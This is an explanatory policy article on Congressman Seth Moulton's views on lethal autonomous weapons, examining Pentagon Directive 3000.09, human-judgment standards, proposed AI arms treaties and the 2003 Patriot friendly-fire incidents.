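# Seth Moulton on lethal autonomous weapons and human control of force

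## Moulton's role and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons

Seth Moulton is a Democratic congressman from Massachusetts. Since 2020 he has urged the US military to adopt artificial intelligence faster, while warning against weapons that kill without a human decision. These are usually called lethal autonomous weapons. Once someone has activated them, they can select and attack targets with no further action by a human operator. The US military's main rules for them are in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, so any judgment of Moulton's position depends on what that directive requires.

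Moulton earned a physics degree at Harvard in 2001 and joined the Marine Corps a few months before the September 11 attacks. He served four tours in Iraq as an infantry officer between 2003 and 2008 and led one of the first platoons to enter Baghdad. At Nasiriyah in 2003, he went to help a Marine wounded by friendly fire. He entered the House of Representatives in January 2015, where he sits on the Armed Services Committee and has served on its Strategic Forces subcommittee, whose work includes the budget for nuclear forces. As of early December 2026, he represents Massachusetts's 6th district, but he lost the Democratic Senate primary to the incumbent, Ed Markey, by 30 points on September 1, and his successor takes over the House seat in January 2027.

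### Who selects the target

The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by whether an operator selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A semi-autonomous one attacks only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. An operator who sends a missile against one known column is therefore using it semi-autonomously, while an operator who sends it to roam an area for any tank of that model is not. Operator-supervised weapons are autonomous weapons that an operator can stop before the damage becomes unacceptable.

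*A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), an Army War College monograph, gives examples of autonomy in weapons from decades before the current excitement about AI. The Army's Sense and Destroy Armor shell was semi-autonomous. Gunners chose the enemy formation, and each shell then released two submunitions on parachutes, which scanned a circle about 150 meters across and fired down at any vehicle they found. These shells destroyed nearly 50 vehicles in Iraq in 2003. The Patriot air-defense system can run in an operator-supervised mode, in which it fires at incoming missiles without approval while its crew watches and can override it. The Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s was more autonomous, though it was never used against an enemy. Sailors would have fired it toward an enemy ship beyond the horizon, and the missile would then have switched on its radar and searched for a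 target on its own.

Public debate mostly uses terms that do not appear in the Pentagon's directive. With a human "in the loop", a person must approve each attack; with a human "on the loop", a person can supervise the weapon and stop it; with humans "out of the loop", nobody has a part in it after activation. *The Debate About Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Has Reached a Fever Pitch* (*Washington Journal of Law, Technology & Arts*, 2021) matches these terms to the Pentagon's classes but acknowledges that some weapons fit none of them neatly. Israel's Harpy, for instance, usually launches with specific objectives already programmed, but can then loiter for up to two and a half hours. The match is also loose for a homing shell that counts as semi-autonomous, since nobody approves its final strike.

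### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive covers armed platforms and guided munitions, from design to use in combat. It excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and mines. Excluding mines is a little odd, because the Navy's Mark 60 CAPTOR seems to fit the definition of an autonomous weapon almost word for word. This Cold War mine, which Deveraux also describes, lay on the seabed, listened for submarines and launched a torpedo when it detected one.

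The central standard in the Pentagon's rules is that designers must build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "target selection", but not "appropriate" or "human judgment".

The directive requires developers to test hardware and software under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended; if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from an operator. Deveraux writes that a weapon unable to reach an operator must destroy itself or return to base, but the directive contains no such rule. The controls must make clear which actions fall to the operator and which to the machine, and the military services must certify that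 operators have had the right training. If engineers change the system after its initial operational trials, testers must check that the safety features still work. The directive defines minimizing failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

Autonomous weapons outside a few exempt uses also need the approval of three senior officials, twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. At this stage they judge the design and plans, checking whether commanders will be able to exercise judgment over the weapon, whether the planned way of using it accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and whether lawyers have completed a preliminary review.

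Before troops get the weapon for operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research chief's place in the review. The officials must see that trials have assessed the weapon under realistic conditions and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behavior. The legal review must be complete, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the environment or the data that could cause failures. An approved weapon goes back through both reviews if its algorithms, missions, targets, surroundings or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially.

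Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed drones are also exempt if they target only equipment. The only other exemption is for autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. All of these weapons must still undergo testing and legal review.

The exemption for defensive weapons seems sensible because a crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, but it can still endanger people, since aircraft count as equipment even when people are inside them. The best-known US air-defense accidents that Deveraux lists are the shooting down of an Iranian airliner in 1988 and a British fighter jet in 2003.

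In cases of urgent military need, any of the four reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the senior review. The waiver clause does not cover the testing duties or the human-judgment standard. Congress has since required the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any waiver and give the reasons and the expected duration, according to a summary of the law by the Emerging Technology Observatory.

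Outsiders cannot tell how strictly the reviewers apply these rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through the senior review. Asked about the reviews at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (DefenseScoop, 2023) reports that the Pentagon still would not discuss them with reporters that autumn. Few weapons may have needed the review, or the Pentagon may be keeping the cases secret. Either way, there are no public decisions that show what "appropriate" means in practice.

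### Neither a ban nor a duty to approve each attack

Many people have misread the directive, including people who work under it. A former official from the office that rewrote it recalled in War on the Rocks that advocacy groups seemed to imagine a Pentagon basement full of killer robots, while many people in the Pentagon believed that autonomous weapons were prohibited. According to an analysis in Lawfare, the policy neither prohibits nor permits any particular type of weapon, and only identifies which ones need extra scrutiny before development.

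The definitions also rule out any general duty to approve each attack. An autonomous weapon attacks without further human input, and the senior officials can approve such weapons. If a person had to approve every strike, no weapon could meet the definition and the officials would have nothing to review. People can therefore exercise the human judgment earlier, when they choose the area, hours and kinds of target and decide to activate the weapon. Whoever authorizes or operates it must still follow the laws of war and the rules of engagement, but a commander can satisfy the directive without anyone seeing the target before the weapon hits it.

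### The 2023 revision and the 2026 order

The Pentagon issued the original directive in November 2012 and the current version, a modest revision, on January 25, 2023. Garamone (2023), in the Pentagon's own notice, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, attributed the revision to advances in technology and changes in the department and the security environment, and described the core as unchanged. Breaking Defense counted 24 pages in the new version, up from 15. The additions included the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for deciding which weapons need senior review, and a working group to support the reviewers, but no major new limits on development.

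The 2012 definition, which the Federation of American Scientists quoted at the time, referred to intervention by "a human operator". The 2023 version refers only to "an operator", but the meaning is the same because the new glossary defines an operator as a person. Human Rights Watch found the revision inadequate, partly because it did not radically change the policy.

A larger rewrite of the directive may be under way or already finished. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 gave the defense secretary 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The center's analysts want the directive's definitions to cover the software that links sensors to weapons as well as the weapons themselves. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need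 an Overhaul*, prefers updating the definitions to starting over. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected to the pace. In a letter reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he asked what the Pentagon was doing to keep a rushed revision from causing unintended harm to Americans and allies.

The 90 days ended on September 3. As of early December, it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version, so the January 2023 rules may no longer be in force. The Pentagon is also preparing an Autonomous Warfare Command to build up uncrewed forces across the services, and aims to begin initial operations by October 1, 2027, according to Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. Whichever version applies at that point will govern many more weapons than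 the 2012 directive did.

### Human judgment or human control

Many governments want a different standard, "meaningful human control". In September 2025, 42 states called for it in a joint statement to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons, according to The Cove, an Australian Army site. The United States prefers "judgment" to "control". Deveraux explains the difference using the kill chain, the steps from finding a target to striking it. Meaningful human control concerns human involvement throughout the chain, while appropriate human judgment is more permissive and concerns only the critical parts.

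Neither phrase has an agreed definition, and delegates to the UN talks have complained that both are vague. Britain combines the two in its doctrine, promising meaningful human control through "context-appropriate human involvement". So the choice of words does not by itself determine how a military will behave.

In one of Deveraux's scenarios, a unit sends loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find a target, over a road that the enemy must use for ammunition and fuel. Their instructions may let them attack whenever three or more vehicles are present, or when they identify a bulk fuel carrier. If communications fail, they continue the mission and could strike without any human knowing. Deveraux thinks that such a mission can meet the American standard, since trained staff planned it and a commander authorized it. It is hard to see how it could meet a standard of human control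 through the whole kill chain. Three civilian trucks would also pass the three-vehicle test, so protecting civilians would depend on how sure the planners were that none would use the road.

Deveraux is an Army major writing in a personal capacity, so his monograph does not represent the Army's position, but it shows how unsettled the standard remains among officers who may have to apply it. He complains that the directive uses "appropriate" nearly two dozen times without explaining what a commander should do, and that the duty to use a weapon "with appropriate care" could apply to any weapon. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, made a similar complaint in 2021. Deveraux wants the Pentagon to specify who needs certification, which commanders may release the weapons, what restrictions apply to targets and areas, and how investigators should handle mistakes. A legal attack planned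 by certified staff would then count as appropriate judgment.

Those proposals would give the standard some content, but the theory behind them is weaker. Deveraux argues that a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon, give it its mission and decide where to use it. He wants to redefine the loop so that no weapon could count as outside human control, but a requirement for human control would then restrain no one, because every weapon would meet it.

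Deveraux's evidence on supervised weapons is awkward for the Pentagon as well. Operators tend to trust the machine's output, and a missile attack may leave no time to overrule it, so they may have little power to intervene in practice. Deveraux concludes that the decisions made before a weapon is activated matter most. Someone who favors meaningful human control could take the same evidence as a reason to keep some weapons out of service. The January 2023 directive leaves that choice to the officials who review each weapon.

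## The call for a "Geneva Conventions" for military AI, 2020 to 2023

In September 2020, the House's Future of Defense Task Force urged the United States to win a race to build AI and also to lead the world in limiting it. Moulton chaired the task force with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, and it had four members from each party. The first recommendation in the House Armed Services Committee's *Future of Defense Task Force Report 2020* (2020) was that, "using the Manhattan Project as a model", the country "must undertake and win the artificial intelligence race". The task force wanted every major weapons program to evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before receiving funding.

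The second recommendation was for the United States to "lead in the formulation and ratification of a global ...". The task force wanted a treaty "in the vein of the Geneva Conventions", with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention as other models. It would cover both civilian and military AI. Democracies would lead the drafting, but the goal was for all nations to sign, especially those developing or using AI. The treaty would establish accountability, promote transparency, ensure fairness and limit harmful uses, and it would include a code of ethics and privacy protections. States could amend it as the technology changed.

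The recommendation covers a lot for one treaty and does not specify which military uses count as harmful. It also does not mention inspection or enforcement, although the chemical and nuclear treaties both rely on international inspectors. The task force discussed lethal autonomous weapons separately and did not recommend a ban, but it noted that the Pentagon's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", was open to broad interpretation.

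*Pentagon Is Clinging to Aging Technologies, House Panel Warns* (2020), a news report on the website of Moulton's office, described the Republican signatures as a surprise because the Trump administration had resisted such treaties for cyberweapons and AI. The article also raised the objection, which has become stronger since, that nuclear and chemical weapons were largely in the hands of states, while criminals, terrorists and teenagers can use AI.

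### Arms control in the 2019 campaign

Moulton had called for arms control over AI weapons before the task force existed. In a speech at the Brookings Institution in February 2019, which his office published as *Moulton Unveils Strong, Progressive Foreign Policy Vision for A New Era* (2019), he said that authoritarian governments had a built-in advantage in developing these weapons because surveillance gives them more data and they may not follow the same moral principles in using the weapons. He thought the United States should consider limits on AI-powered autonomous weapons "much sooner than later", but the speech did not mention the Geneva Conventions. He repeated the call for arms control on April 29 as a presidential candidate, as Defense Daily's *2020 Candidate Moulton Calls for New Arms, New Arms Control* reported, and left the race on August 23.

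In 2019, Moulton told the Brookings audience that good arms control makes everyone safer but also gives the United States an advantage. Four years earlier, he had wanted a worldwide convention to limit the spread of drones, because the United States was far ahead and a limit might have preserved its lead. He admitted that this idea might not have worked.

Later that month, in a discussion published as the Hudson Institute's *Conversations on National Security and U.S. Naval Power* (2019), he cited the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as a model. It banned American and Soviet land-based missiles of that range but did not cover air- or sea-based ones, in which he said the United States was technically ahead. He wanted deals on AI and cyberweapons to "favor us, not our adversaries".

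This is awkward to say in public before a negotiation. But the 1987 treaty shows that a rival may accept a deal that favors the United States if the rival also gains something. The Soviet Union secured the removal of American missiles in Europe that could have reached it within minutes. However, when Moulton praised the treaty, it was already collapsing after Washington had accused Russia of deploying a banned missile.

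### The case for faster adoption

By November 2022, Moulton thought the Pentagon was failing to follow either half of the task force's advice. At another Hudson Institute event, covered in DefenseScoop's *HASC lawmaker Seth Moulton urges faster adoption — and more restraint*, he said that every new weapons system should have an AI component or be able to take one. Lawmakers were looking for ways to force the Pentagon to do this. He also wanted it to develop many more pilotless aircraft. AI had beaten human pilots in the AlphaDogfight Trials, simulated air battles run by a Pentagon research agency, and computers already flew perhaps 90% of a commercial flight.

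His examples are good evidence that software can fly an aircraft, but an autopilot does not choose whom to kill and a simulated dogfight has no civilians in it. Moulton similarly distinguished whether pilots trust AI to fly from the ethics of how militaries use it, and said the country was "very, very far behind" on the ethics. He wanted the United States to lead on a treaty and planned to involve private companies in working out the rules.

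Moulton thinks the military can both adopt AI and restrain its use, partly because he expects adoption to help with restraint. According to Fox News' *The High-Stakes Race To Militarize Artificial Intelligence*, he believes that using AI on the battlefield will limit civilian casualties and give the United States an advantage. He also wrote in a May 2023 op-ed, quoted in MassLive's *Congressman Seth Moulton concerned US falling behind other countries in AI* (2023), that if America falls short, "someone else will set the moral guardrails" for the use of AI.

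In an October 2020 conversation with Moulton, published as *Rising to the Challenge* (Clark and Patt 2020), Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute doubted that the Manhattan Project comparison fitted AI, since AI already existed and the Pentagon mainly needed to put it into more programs. Moulton answered that physicists had also already known the science of the bomb, and had raced to make it usable before Germany did. He added that many of them then devoted their lives to making sure nobody used it.

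The argument about influence is only partly convincing. A country with no advanced AI weapons has little to offer in a negotiation, but the country in the lead has the least reason to accept limits. Its rivals may suspect that a treaty is meant to keep them behind, which is more or less what Moulton wanted the drone convention to do.

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who had testified to the task force, agreed with Moulton about speed, writing that the Pentagon needed to adopt responsible AI faster or risk losing its military superiority (Flournoy, 2023). But moving too fast is also a risk. The Arms Control Association's *ChatGPT Sparks U.S. Debate Over Military Use of AI* reported that even some people who expected AI to strengthen American forces worried about accidents and enemy interference.

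### How far behind was the United States?

In May 2023, Moulton told a POLITICO newsletter that the United States was spending half as much as China on AI as a share of its defense plans (Berg and Chatterjee, *AI vs. Nukes*, 2023). Two months later, a House subcommittee on which he sat heard very different figures (House Armed Services Committee, *Man and Machine*, 2024). Ro Khanna, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, said he understood that China was spending almost 10 times as much as a share of its military budget. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, testified that China was on track to spend about three times as much as the US government. He put AI at 1% to 2% of the Chinese military's budget and 0.1% to 0.2% of the Pentagon's.

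Wang's two comparisons are consistent because China's defense budget is smaller. It was officially about $225 billion in 2023, against the $760 billion that Moulton gave for the Pentagon, so a share 10 times as large comes to about three times as many dollars. Moulton's figure is inconsistent with Wang's, because if China's share were only double, it would be spending about 60 cents for every American dollar.

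These numbers are too unreliable to support strong conclusions. Many analysts think that China spends more on its military than it admits, and neither Moulton nor Wang explained what counted as spending on AI. Wang also ran a company that sold AI services to the Pentagon. The figures for government spending also leave out private investment, which Wang agreed was enormous in the United States.

### Letting the services go first

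In 2023, Moulton wanted to speed up the military's use of AI by letting the armed services compete. He told The Cipher Brief on May 30 that he had been privately encouraging service chiefs to get ahead of the Pentagon on AI. He thought a draft House bill to speed up and govern the Pentagon's use of AI was well intended, but that regulation from the top could slow things down further. His example was Force Design 2030, a plan for countering China in the Pacific that the Marine Corps had drawn up without much guidance from above. He accepted that competition might cost more and duplicate work.

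This is hard to reconcile with some of his other complaints. He had told Berg and Chatterjee that the Pentagon had given the services no direction or guidance on AI, and in 2023 he told Fox News that its programs were "piecemeal". Services that act independently will probably produce more piecemeal programs, at least at first.

The approach looks weakest on data. Moulton said the military deletes huge amounts of sensor data because it has nowhere to store it. At the July hearing, Wang wanted the Pentagon to collect such data in one central repository, but competing services have little reason to build one for each other.

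Competition makes more sense for tools like those Moulton described to Fox News, which would get useful data to Marine platoons spread across Pacific islands. The services had less freedom with autonomous weapons because Directive 3000.09 applied to all of them, and moving first did not exempt a service from the senior review.

### The military argument for shared rules

Moulton's case for a treaty is not only humanitarian. At the Hudson Institute in 2022, he warned that in a "free for all" the United States would put more restraints on its weapons than China, which he said did not care about civilian casualties, and that China's weapons would therefore probably be more lethal. He told Fox News much the same about China and Russia in 2023. His argument runs roughly like this:

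1. The United States will restrain its AI weapons to protect civilians, even without a treaty.
2. China and Russia care less about civilians and will restrain theirs less.
3. Less restrained weapons are more lethal, which is an advantage in war.
4. Without shared rules, the United States will therefore be at a disadvantage.
5. The United States should therefore lead in negotiating rules that bind everyone.

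The first premise describes American policy, which a later administration could change. The third is only sometimes true. A weapon that fires at everything wastes ammunition and may hit its own side, and the task force had noted that autonomous weapons might distinguish combatants from civilians more accurately. Restraint probably puts a military at the greatest disadvantage when it takes time, for example when a weapon has to wait for a person to approve its attack.

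The main problem is the step from 4 to 5. Shared rules would remove the disadvantage only if China and Russia obeyed them, and the argument itself implies that they have a reason not to. Seymour (2022), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, shared Moulton's fear of a disadvantage but warned that an outright ban on lethal autonomous weapons would put the United States and similar countries behind. At the Hudson event, Moulton was asking for rules rather than a total ban, so the two positions do not strictly conflict, but anyone choosing between them has to guess how rivals would behave.

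A better version of Moulton's argument is that if the United States will restrain itself anyway, it gives up almost nothing by joining a treaty that requires the same restraint, and even patchy compliance by China and Russia is a gain. This holds only if the treaty demands no more than American policy already does. If the treaty required a person to approve every attack, the United States would have to give up weapons that the Pentagon's directive allows, and cheating by China or Russia would then put it at a disadvantage.

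### Do the precedents fit?

Moulton answered doubts about compliance by arguing that rivals have made such agreements before. He told Berg and Chatterjee that everybody recognizes the risk, and that Washington and Moscow reached many nuclear arms agreements during the Cold War. He went further in telling The Cipher Brief that the world united to limit nuclear weapons shortly after the United States discovered the technology, and that the agreements have prevented their use ever since.

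That history is too generous. The United States used two atomic bombs in 1945, and both superpowers built enormous arsenals before the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968. Fear of retaliation may also explain much of the restraint since then. Each side could destroy the other, so both had a strong reason to bargain. Autonomous drones are useful in ordinary fighting, and a state that expects to win with them has less to fear from an arms race. Stanford FSI's *Today's AI Threat* also criticizes the comparison for equating AI with the sudden, extreme effects of a nuclear attack.

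AI also spreads more easily. Wang told the July hearing that it would probably become ubiquitous, and noted that the United Arab Emirates had already released a large language model for anyone to download. But Wang thought military systems would need military data, which is harder to get. So a treaty among the leading powers might still slow the spread of the most capable weapons, but it could not stop the underlying technology from becoming widely available.

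Verification is harder still. Inspectors can visit missile sites and count the missiles, but the limits on an autonomous weapon may exist only in its software. Moulton illustrated the problem, apparently without meaning to, in an interview with GBH (2023), a Boston public broadcaster. He imagined someone giving Vladimir Putin a robot that would limit civilian casualties in Ukraine unless Putin turned off a switch, after which it would kill everything in its path. An inspector who saw the robot with the switch on would learn little about how Russia would use it. Even if Russia showed inspectors the robot's code, it could load a different version the next day.

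Moulton did not explain in these interviews how anyone would check the software. He did address imperfect compliance, telling Fox News that countries have violated the Geneva Conventions "but they've helped a lot". This is a fair point about protecting people. The conventions do not depend on inspectors counting weapons, and they work partly because each side may hold the other's prisoners. It answers the military problem less well, because a treaty that only one side obeys leaves that side with the same disadvantage as before.

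The Geneva Conventions already apply to AI weapons. An army that sends a robot to kill everyone in a village breaks the laws of war, whatever software it runs. A new agreement would have to add something specific to machines, such as a rule on which decisions a person must make. By 2023, that question was one of Moulton's main concerns.

The ban on blinding lasers, which Moulton raised with The Cipher Brief, is probably his best precedent. States agreed to it in 1995, before armies had used such weapons widely, and under the same UN convention that now hosts the talks on autonomous weapons. As Moulton said, the lasers are fairly easy to make, yet armies do not use them, so a ban can hold without control over the technology. But the ban covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently, and armies gave up little by accepting it because they had plenty of other ways to fight. Autonomy,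 by contrast, could improve many kinds of weapon. Doctors can also recognize a laser injury, while a wound from a drone strike looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target.

A narrow promise therefore seems more realistic than the treaty on all AI that the task force proposed. The United States and China have since agreed that AI should never decide to use nuclear weapons, as ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* discusses. Both governments have an interest in keeping that promise. Moulton had not settled on anything so specific by July 2023, when he told MassLive that the problem needed "some big thinking on, like a Geneva convention or something".

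## The 2023 warnings about machines that decide to kill

On May 24, 2023, Moulton warned in a *Boston Globe* op-ed that "AI could be as dangerous as nuclear weapons", a line GBH quoted when it interviewed him that week. In a passage that MassLive quoted, he wrote that it would be "very difficult to pull back" once someone else had set the moral limits on AI. He thought regulating all of AI was hopeless and wanted Congress to concentrate on the most dangerous uses, with warfare high on the list.

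The Cipher Brief asked Moulton on May 30 for his principal concerns. He named AI that "kills without human, and therefore moral, decision making" and AI programmed to disregard the Geneva Conventions and other long-held limits on how armies fight. He called this a quick take and said there were probably more principles to add.

A weapon could raise either concern without the other. It could choose its own targets and still obey the laws of war, or it could be used in a massacre where a person approved every shot. The phrase "human, and therefore moral" blurs the two, since people make plenty of immoral decisions. Moulton probably meant that only a human can make a moral decision at all. If so, his objection holds even for a machine that makes fewer mistakes than a soldier.

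An article from Georgia Tech argues that lethal autonomous weapons "may counterintuitively help protect civilians better than soldiers". If so, requiring humans to make the decisions would lead to more civilian deaths. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, and Jessica Dorsey, a law professor, take the other side in a 2026 article that Asia Times republished. The laws of war require an attacker to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Schwarz and Dorsey argue that this judgment depends on context, so technical accuracy does not make an attack lawful. They also think only humans can understand what it means to respect another person's dignity.

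Their point about weighing harm seems stronger than the one about dignity. An artillery crew firing at a map reference miles away never sees the people it kills, which hardly seems to respect their dignity more than a drone would. Moulton did not settle the matter either. He told GBH that war could get out of hand if robots were not properly programmed to follow the rules of war. That suggests properly programmed robots might be acceptable, but his objection to machines deciding to kill would rule them out too.

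### The Patriot's button

Moulton cited the Patriot air-defense system, then protecting Ukraine, as an example of a weapon that keeps a human involved. He told GBH that it was mainly autonomous and found targets on its own, but that an operator still had to "push the button" before it fired.

This is true of Patriot's semi-automatic mode but not of its automatic mode, in which it fires unless someone stops it. Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked with the system on and off for more than 35 years, explains this in *Patriot Wars*. Moulton was talking about incoming missiles, and for ballistic missiles the process is too complex and too fast for a person to approve each step. The person who presses the button also may not be the one who decided to fire. Slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) describe a crew in which one officer identifies the target and decides whether to engage,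 and an assistant fires.

Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where there are more aircraft and identification is harder. The Army first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed after crews used it against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991, and in Hawley's view the Army came to trust it too much. He described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper.

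During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and probably stopped every one. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory panel, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate could lead to a disaster.

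The first aircraft, on March 22, was a British Tornado. Patriot's software classified it as a missile that homes in on radars. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage, and had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, according to the UK Ministry of Defence. They fired. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the software would probably have reclassified it. The Cove notes that a second aircraft was flying with the Tornado and that its identification signal was working. The crew didn't know this, and would have been more likely to override the computer if they had.

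After that accident, commanders wanted targets checked again before any launcher fired, so they put the launchers on standby but left the batteries in automatic mode. Then radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them, but the first available launcher fired automatically. The interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18.

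A rule requiring someone to press a button might have saved the F/A-18, because nobody had decided to fire. It would not have saved the Tornado, because the crew that shot it down did decide to fire. Their screen had mislabeled the aircraft, they had a minute to think, and their training discouraged doubt. The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. Hawley is less hopeful that this would help, because people are bad at watching for rare errors in a machine that nearly always works. He writes that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated, and that officials have treated a "warm body" at the console as enough human control.

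Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, has a similar worry. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, from March 2026, he sees more danger in generals who trust their dashboards too much than in killer drones. A House bill described in the Washington Examiner's *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* offers one possible remedy. For five years, it would require people to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, which is the kind of check the Tornado's crew needed.

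Checking a target takes time, and a Patriot crew that hesitates over a real missile may die. With an attack weapon, a delay more often means only that the target gets away. It is therefore more reasonable to require careful human approval for attack drones than for missile defense. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the computer scientist Stuart Russell excludes antimissile systems from his argument as "autonomous but not lethal" because they target missiles, not people. That makes Patriot an easy case for Moulton, as long as the system identifies its targets correctly.

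### Who answers for a wrongful killing

The accountability gap is the worry that no person can fairly be held responsible for an unlawful killing by an autonomous weapon. Suppose a drone mistakes a bus for a troop carrier. The commander relied on tests in which the drone had worked well, the programmers did not know where it would be used, and the operator had no chance to stop it. War-crimes law generally requires intent or recklessness, so each of these people may have a good excuse, and punishing the drone would be pointless.

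Moulton's main objection is close to this, because a person who has to make the moral decision can also answer for it. But in the GBH, POLITICO and Cipher Brief interviews, he did not say who should be responsible when a machine kills wrongly.

The Patriot accidents suggest that involving a human does not ensure accountability. According to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had followed existing procedures and had not been negligent, and the military disciplined nobody. Britain's junior defence minister, Caplin (2004), told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought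 this was unfair hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

Accidents with ordinary weapons often leave no guilty individual either. A government can still compensate the families and dismiss officials who approved a badly tested system. Autonomy probably makes the problem worse by spreading the decision over more people, each of whom can blame someone else. Naming a commander in advance to be responsible for each weapon would help more than adding a button, although that commander might then take the blame for a failure nobody could have foreseen.

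### Putin's switch and accidental war

Moulton worries about machines programmed to ignore the laws of war. His example is a robot that spares civilians until Vladimir Putin turns off a switch, and he told GBH that he could imagine Putin using it "right away". There would be no gap in responsibility in this case, because Putin would have made the decision that led to the deaths. A rule that a human must decide would achieve nothing here, since a human would already be choosing to let the robot kill civilians.

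Moulton said in the same answer that Russia was already "obliterating Ukrainian cities", and it was doing so without any such robot. But the robot would obey every order. Soldiers can refuse to kill everyone in a village, or tell a reporter about it afterward, so a massacre on foot needs many willing people, while a single person could flip the robot's switch. A real weapon would probably have no single switch, but it might have a list of permitted targets or a required level of certainty, and an army could loosen either.

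Schwarz and Dorsey warn in Asia Times that a simple sensor or computer error could set off accidental escalation. In 2003, a Patriot system acted on a false missile track and hit an aircraft. If the aircraft had belonged to a nervous rival in peacetime, the rival might have fired back. With automatic weapons on both sides, the exchange could grow before either government knew how it had started. On an 80,000 Hours podcast, Paul Scharre, who studies autonomous weapons, described a possible future in which combat moves too fast for humans to respond. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2019) also warned that the difficulty of working out who is responsible for an autonomous weapon's actions would add to the danger. A government that cannot tell whether an attack was accidental may assume it was ordered.

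It remains uncertain how likely this is. A speaker in Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) said that AI might make crises safer by giving leaders more time to decide, though more people argue the opposite. The speaker also said that leaders could misjudge the technology by trusting an algorithm too much, as the Patriot crews did, or by ignoring one that was right.

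Moulton touched on accidents only briefly. Berg and Chatterjee reported that he wanted ethical rules to prevent an "automated or unintended atrocity", but he did not describe weapons on two sides reacting to each other. That danger would have been a better argument for his treaty than Putin's switch. A ruler who is willing to kill civilians will want to keep that option, but almost no government wants a war started by a faulty sensor. Rivals could, for example, agree to keep armed drones away from each other's borders, which would not require inspecting any software.

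### As dangerous as nuclear weapons?

In November 2022, before the op-ed, Moulton warned that AI weapons might eventually become more dangerous than atomic weapons and were "certainly headed in that trajectory", DefenseScoop reported. The op-ed treated the two dangers as equal, but he later told Berg and Chatterjee that "this is much more dangerous". He gave them mostly political reasons. He had seen no effort to limit AI like the early one to limit the bomb, and he thought the United States was losing its leverage to set standards as its rivals raced to develop AI.

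Those are reasons to think that governments are handling AI badly, but they do not show that AI weapons can do as much damage as nuclear weapons. A single nuclear warhead can destroy a city, while an attacker would need a vast number of drones to kill as many people. Very large swarms would narrow the difference, because a few people could launch them. But a nuclear weapon cannot spare the civilians in a city it hits, whereas Moulton credited Patriot with saving thousands of lives and expected AI to reduce civilian casualties. Wanting as few as possible makes sense for nuclear weapons, but it is a poor guide to AI, which Moulton wanted in every new weapons system.

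The comparison with nuclear weapons had some support at the July 2023 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee. Alexandr Wang of Scale AI expected AI to have a similar impact, and Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, agreed. Kitchen added that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, meant "instant proliferation". But both were discussing AI across the military, including logistics and cyberattacks, so their agreement is only weak evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

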